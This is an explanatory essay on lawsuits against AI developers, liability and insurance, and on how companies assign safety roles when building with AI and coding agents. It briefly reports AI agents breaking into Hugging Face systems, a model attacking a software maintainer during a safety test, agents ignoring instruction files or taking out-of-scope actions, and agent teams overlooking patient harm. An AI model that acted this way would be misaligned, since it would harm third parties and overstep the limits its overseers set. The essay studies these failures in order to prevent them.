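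The Raines argue in their strict liability claim that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (a 2026 article in a University of Minnesota law journal). OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company answered that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

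Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still write something dangerous in another reply, so the number of referrals doesn't show whether the product was safe. A jury would have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot, whereas Robles had to show only that he couldn't order a pizza.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including content blocking and access to emergency services. It attributed the timing to recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, without naming the family. Such safeguards take more than a day to design, so the suit may have sped up the announcement more than the engineering. OpenAI also said it would introduce parental controls. These measures came soon after the suit and address some of its complaints, but no court ordered them.

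The case is still pending. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated it with eleven others in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, explains in its *Case Update* that one court will now handle the preparation for trial and the issues the cases share. The claims should take less work to prove, since every family can use the same evidence about how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o, the model involved.

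The plaintiffs have also had to find substitutes for a standard. Four of the eight cases described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cite California's ban on assisting a suicide under negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. But the ban gives developers no threshold to test a model against, and a judge could not order OpenAI to comply with it the way Judge Bernal ordered Domino's to meet WCAG.

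Courts can still order specific steps. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept his account suspended and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so that part of the order maintained a step the company had already taken, and it applied to only one user.

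### Repairs, settlements and bankruptcy

Suits over social media suggest that many of the AI cases will settle. YouTube reached a confidential settlement a month before a trial in Los Angeles, according to *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026). A bellwether is a test case that helps both sides estimate what many similar claims are worth. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection in November, which ended the second such trial. A family may reasonably prefer a certain payment to years of litigation, but other developers can't learn what to repair from a confidential agreement.

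State governments have more freedom to insist on public terms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company on 14 October. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed later in October, seeking restrictions on ChatGPT, penalties and oversight, according to *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (International Business Times UK, 2026).

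The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. This may be easier to prove than the cause of a death, because a court can compare the company's advertising with what the company knew. But a company can stop making the claim without changing the product, much as accessiBe is still allowed to sell its widget.

Lawsuits could create a market for something like that widget. A vendor might offer a filter that adds a helpline number to the reply when it finds alarming words, and advertise it as protection from liability. The filter would have value because some users would call the number. But OpenAI's defence shows why a company might buy one even if the underlying model stayed the same: the company could cite every referral as evidence that it tried to help.

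The states also cite warnings from whistleblowers and OpenAI's admissions about its agents breaking into systems at Hugging Face. Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases argue that too little testing is itself negligent, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If courts accept that argument, it would be a mistake for a company's lawyers to conclude from the states' evidence that it is safer not to look for faults or write them down. A developer that tested, found a fault and repaired it would be in a better position than one with no records. A developer that found the fault and released the model anyway would be in the worst position.

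A company also has to survive long enough to pay. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". That statement doesn't show how much the lawsuits contributed, and Harrison Dupré also describes serious revenue problems. Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2023. According to Character.AI's *Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform in December, subject to court approval.

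Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits and makes injured people compete with other creditors for the company's remaining assets. The service is due to continue under its new owner. The founders had returned to Google two years earlier in a $2.7 billion deal. That deal moved much of the value out of the company before most claimants could reach it. Garcia's decision to also sue Google and the founders looks sensible in hindsight.

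### A suit to stop frontier development

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November 2026 under California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups want a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

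This suit concerns a danger to everyone and doesn't depend on one user's injury. Some of the evidence is easy to get because the warnings are public, and California courts can make a losing defendant pay the fees of plaintiffs who enforce an important public right. But a private plaintiff under the state's unfair competition law must normally have lost money or property, and the risk of a future catastrophe is not such a loss. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed an organisation to count as a loss the resources it had spent responding to a company's practice, which may help the nonprofits.

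The remedy is the harder problem, because a judge who ordered a halt would have to define which models it covered and what evidence of safety would end it, with no accepted test to rely on. The companies can argue that elected legislators should make that decision. The nonprofits' best answer is that a court has to act beforehand because it can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe on the scale the companies' own leaders describe. Even if the nonprofits win, engineers would not learn from a halt which check to add to their work.

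### Proposals to change the conditions

Congress could make lawsuits against AI developers easier to bring. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 attacked during AISI's test was such a third party. A clear liability rule would spare the next victim much of the argument over whether the developer, the tester or nobody was at fault.

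The clause would do less for families like the Raines, whose child was a user. Garcia asked senators for changes closer to their needs, including giving parents access to their children's data, which would make faults easier to see from outside. She also wanted Congress to preserve state product liability law and to require safety testing and crisis protocols, which could give courts a standard to enforce.

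Developers can reasonably object that they don't control what others build. If the bus company connects a model to its refund system without an approval step, it is better placed than the developer to prevent a bad payment. Making the developer pay for everything would give the bus company less reason to be careful. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because their developers can't see how people use them. Strict rules could also favour the largest companies, which can afford claims that would ruin a small competitor. A law could partly address these objections by dividing liability according to who controlled the failed safeguard, though that would bring back some of the expensive arguments about fault.

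### Harms that liability handles badly

A company that thinks only about money will pay for a safeguard if it costs less than the damages it expects to avoid. Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. The company's expected payment is smaller, because some victims never prove their case and nobody can collect more than the company has. The following figures are invented, for a company that can pay at most $100 million:

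| Fault | Chance per year | Total loss | Chance that victims win | Expected harm | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund errors | 100% | $1 million | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 |
| A user's death | 10% | $10 million | 50% | $1 million | $500,000 |
| A catastrophe | 0.1% | $100 billion | 50% | $100 million | $50,000 |

A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year and prevents the fault would be worth buying in every row, but the company would save money only by preventing the death. It would do too little about refund errors because passengers don't notice them or don't bother to sue. It would neglect the catastrophe because it would go bankrupt long before paying for the damage. A start-up that has never had a serious accident may also treat a 0.1% risk as zero.

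Tracing harm is difficult even when the victims are known. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. When an agent quietly inserts a weakness into software and a criminal uses it a year later, the victims may never connect the two events.

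The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages when a smaller accident revealed that a developer had also risked a disaster too large to compensate. The developer would then pay for some of the larger risk while it still had money. This works only if a smaller accident happens first, and a judge or jury would have to estimate the harm from a disaster that didn't happen.

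Insurance could turn a rare loss into a yearly cost. An insurer that has to pay claims has reason to ask about safety tests before it sells a policy, and to charge more or refuse cover if the answers are poor. Deployers would feel this pressure even if nobody sued them. However, insurers need past claims to set their prices, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large ones had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A company could still infer from an exclusion that its insurer considered the risk serious, but the insurer would no longer have a reason to ask about safety tests.

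Early cases can show insurers and other developers what goes wrong. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues that precedents from the Raine case could affect every AI product. The group supports this kind of litigation, and no verdict has yet tested its prediction. But a public judgment or settlement that required age checks, crisis protocols and action on flagged conversations would give insurers a list of safeguards to ask about in their application forms. They could ask the bus company whether its refund tool has an approval step and whether anyone has evaluated the current prompt, and a program can check both answers.

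## Safety roles and habits in teams that build with AI

If an insurer asks whether the bus company's refund tool has an approval step and it doesn't, someone at the company has to build one. Large AI companies employ specialists for this kind of work, but at the bus company it will probably fall to a product manager or an engineer who already has a full-time job.

### Who does the work and who can delay a release

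Microsoft has something close to an accessibility champions network, but for "responsible AI", which is what companies usually call work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a council of senior executives, division leaders who carry out its policies, and champions in the product groups who help colleagues apply the company's Responsible AI Standard.

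The champions work alongside a central review. An employee answers a few factual questions about a planned release, and the answers determine which requirements apply. Products that could injure someone or affect their access to healthcare, for example, go through a "Sensitive Uses" review. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features and more than 450 sensitive uses. These totals don't show how often a reviewer changed or delayed a release.

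One of the sensitive cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings. Its developers made it ask for the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions.

OpenAI has written down who can delay a new model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. OpenAI says a board committee can delay a release until the company has addressed the committee's safety concerns. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had used this power, which is better evidence that the power works in practice than the written rule alone. But a board committee can't examine every edit to a system prompt, so somebody closer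 to the product also needs the power to stop a release.

In ordinary companies, the safety role often falls to the product manager. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) drew on 25 interviews and a survey of more than 300 people in product management. It reports that they acted less when they were unsure what responsible AI required or felt that responsibility was spread among many people. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where there was leadership commitment and company principles. The survey can't show that the commitment caused the practices, because well-run companies may have both.

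A single specialist may not be enough either. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a startup where one governance officer translated the EU AI Act into technical language and tried to get colleagues' attention while they prepared to launch a product. A 90-minute workshop involved the whole team and made the officer's work visible, but it didn't give anyone more time for the work. The officer remained responsible for compliance.

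### From volunteers to job titles

Responsible-AI work has become more professional since the first studies of it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, a few motivated employees usually did the work in their own way. Some developers discovered bias by accident, and others started informal checks after a casual chat with colleagues. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated jobs and established test procedures. Some companies include documentation in employees' performance targets.

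Resources for responsible AI work have not kept up with the job titles. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2021) reported that commercial pressure left too little time and money for the work, and Deng and colleagues found the same complaint in studies from 2024 and 2025. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Managers frequently object when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and startups have even more trouble making time for it.

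Most of this evidence comes from what employees told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore useful for understanding how people experience the work, but it offers little evidence about whether the work made products safer.

Champions also tend to reach colleagues who already care. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers set out to improve an organisation's templates and checklists, but after sitting in on its meetings, they concluded that employees' resistance to using them was the more pressing problem. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) reports that teams are more likely to use such resources when they are built into the platforms where teams already develop or monitor models. axe-core gained a similar advantage when Google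 put it in Chrome.

### Accessibility inside an AI company

In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) examined whether the large technology company where they worked was well placed to apply its long-standing accessibility rules to AI. From 81 responses to a screening questionnaire, they chose 25 people for hour-long interviews, including data scientists, safety analysts, product managers and user experience staff. All 25 had worked on generative AI products, but only 12 had worked on accessibility projects, so the study shows what happens when accessibility depends largely on people with other jobs.

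The company had separate guidelines for accessibility and responsible AI. The accessibility guidelines were detailed, much like WCAG, and mostly covered ordinary screens and apps. The responsible-AI guidelines were broader and were changing during the interviews. Missing captions clearly fell under the accessibility guidelines. An image model that drew a disabled person as an angry old man in a wheelchair seemed to fall under the responsible-AI guidelines, but responsible-AI reviews concentrated on characteristics such as gender and race. One safety analyst said that in testing "we never focused on disability".

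Accessibility and safety rules sometimes conflicted. One team wanted to let blind users ask questions about images, but a safety filter blocked sexual content. A safety analyst argued that if sighted users could see a picture, blind users should be able to get a description of it. A person with authority over both sets of rules has to settle that disagreement, because no automated check can.

Teams could forget even a clear requirement. A user experience manager recalled that people panicked when they realised a voice product had no captions. She blamed the lack of an accessibility representative who could have reminded them. She had found an expert on a related project, but lost that help after a reorganisation and layoffs. Another participant remembered a central team with office hours, which tools and templates had since replaced. Ali and colleagues had already identified this problem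 in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of people who try to establish ethical practices in technology companies.

Participants also disagreed about who should pay for repairs. The manager said her software team and a hardware team passed one problem back and forth "like a hot potato". Generative AI adds another team to such disputes, because a product team often can't change the model it builds on.

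The same manager added accessibility to the product's requirements, borrowed testers from another team and kept reminding colleagues for six months, until the company created a formal role. Moharana and colleagues studied only one company and usually interviewed one person per team, so they couldn't compare accounts within a team. But their interviews suggest that accessibility rules written for ordinary software don't automatically carry over to AI products, even when the same company makes both.

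### When an agent writes the code

Accessibility programmes try to change the habits of the people who write code, but at some companies AI agents now write most of the code. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The Decoder reports that Claude's share of production code was in the low single digits before February 2025.

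Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that people still typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. An engineer at the bus company might therefore decide to add a refund tool, while the agent decides how to write the approval step, or leaves it out if nobody asked for one.

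Developers can give an agent standing instructions in a text file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which it reads at the start of a session. *Agent READMEs* (Li and Kashiwa, 2025) examined 2,303 of these files. About 76% described test procedures, but only 14.8% mentioned security.

Agents don't always follow the instructions either. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 621 versions of such files with 6,541 code changes that agents made under them. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they consistently followed and instructions they never followed. Part of that split may be because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one code change, so they could only score 0% or 100%. A manual check of 94 of the scripts that judged compliance also found that only 67 correctly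 tested what they were meant to test.

Teams can't always tell from the finished code whether an agent followed its instructions. For example, if the instruction file tells the agent to run the linter, the code doesn't show whether it did. A team can avoid this problem by running the linter in the build pipeline.

Other instructions can become settings that the agent can't override. Claude Code, for example, has permission rules that block an action before the agent takes it. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 CLAUDE.md files and found that only about 4–16% of the security rules it extracted had a matching built-in control. A rule against running a particular command has a matching control, but a rule against putting customers' secrets in logs doesn't, because the model has to judge what counts as a secret. Both kinds of rule look the same in the file, so a developer may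 believe that a control enforces a rule that depends only on the model's judgement.

Written rules are still worth having. Yan cites research in which removing one sentence about the limits of an agent's task raised the agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. The bus company could tell its coding agent never to remove the refund tool's approval step, and deny it permission to edit the file that defines the step. A pipeline test could reject any change that still removes the step.

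### Why teams of agents overlook safety

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which can make the agents less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

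No program could meet both the cost goal and the detection goal. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the detection goal. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average cost per patient would be at least $1,445 even if the program treated nobody unnecessarily. The agents had to choose between saving money and catching more cases.

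Each team had one project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict from one task how a team will do on another.

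Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. The table shows how much several changes raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged across models, and how much of each gain those three behaviours explain.

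| Change to the team | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Share of gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Safety document from the project manager | 15.2 | 6% |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The gain from group chat could have been chance. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not close the gap either. The safety lead had the same responsibility, but it alone had it and could change any file. The document seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

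Combining the document with a lead was the most reliable approach in both programming tasks. An independent ethics lead also helped teams of Opus 4.1 agents write more ethical consulting proposals. But all the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model judged which behaviours had occurred. The sepsis score also rewards caution regardless of cost, since a program could catch every case by treating every patient, at $4,000 each. The experiment shows how to make a team's choices more like a single agent's, which is useful only if the single agent chooses well.

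### Champions and formal authority under fast releases

A champion can influence a product earlier than a central reviewer. The user experience manager got accessibility into the requirements because she was already on the team, whereas a reviewer who first sees a finished product can only ask for repairs. But a champion without authority relies on colleagues' goodwill, and they are least likely to help when a repair would delay a launch.

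Formal authority also fails if nobody uses it. Captions were mandatory for the voice product, and exemptions from the company's accessibility rules needed a senior leader's approval, but the team still overlooked the captions.

Faster coding makes the champion's job harder. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. On a team that sped up that much, a champion who used to read a tenth of the code would now read about an eightieth in the same hours. The champion's time is then better spent writing tests and deciding which changes a person must see.

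The bus company could make one engineer the safety lead for its chatbot, with the right to hold any release that affects refunds. A manager could overrule the engineer but would have to record why. This arrangement borrows from an experiment with agents. Unlike an agent, an employee who delays a launch may harm their career, so the job description should include the right to do so. Colleagues might also stop looking for problems once somebody else has the title. The experiment is somewhat reassuring on this point, since teams of agents with a lead did better than teams in which everyone was responsible.

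### Who shows the team a failure

A blind colleague can show a team within a minute that a button has no name for a screen reader to announce. Teams that build chatbots seldom have a colleague who can show them that the bot wrongly refused a refund, so they have to look for failures elsewhere.

Teams can start by looking for failures in user reports. Deng and colleagues describe teams that record reported failures in internal databases, and Microsoft now has incident response playbooks for 13 topics. But the people worst affected may be unable to report anything. A data scientist interviewed by Moharana and colleagues noted that people with speech disabilities might be unable to use a voice product and so would never give feedback. A passenger who believes the chatbot's wrong answer won't complain either. The bus company's incident reviews should therefore include a random sample of conversations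 that nobody complained about.

Employees from affected groups can find problems before release. At the company in the accessibility study, volunteers tested models from the perspective of different groups, including disabled people. A network of disabled employees collected feedback and took it to senior leaders. The volunteers did this work on top of their own jobs, and a company that depends on it should pay for it.

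Finding people outside the company takes longer. One researcher at the same company wanted to study how well its internal IT support served people who use assistive technology, but approval took so long that the team had moved on to other work. Another said the recruitment policy produced about two disabled participants in a group of 20. A standing panel, with contracts and privacy approval already in place, would suit fast releases better. Microsoft has a youth council of teenagers from several regions who advise it on AI, and a deployer could set up a similar panel of its own customers.

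For the most serious risks, there may be no affected group to ask yet. Near misses are the best substitute, and some have a victim. For example, the maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 attacked during AISI's test could tell engineers what the attack was like.
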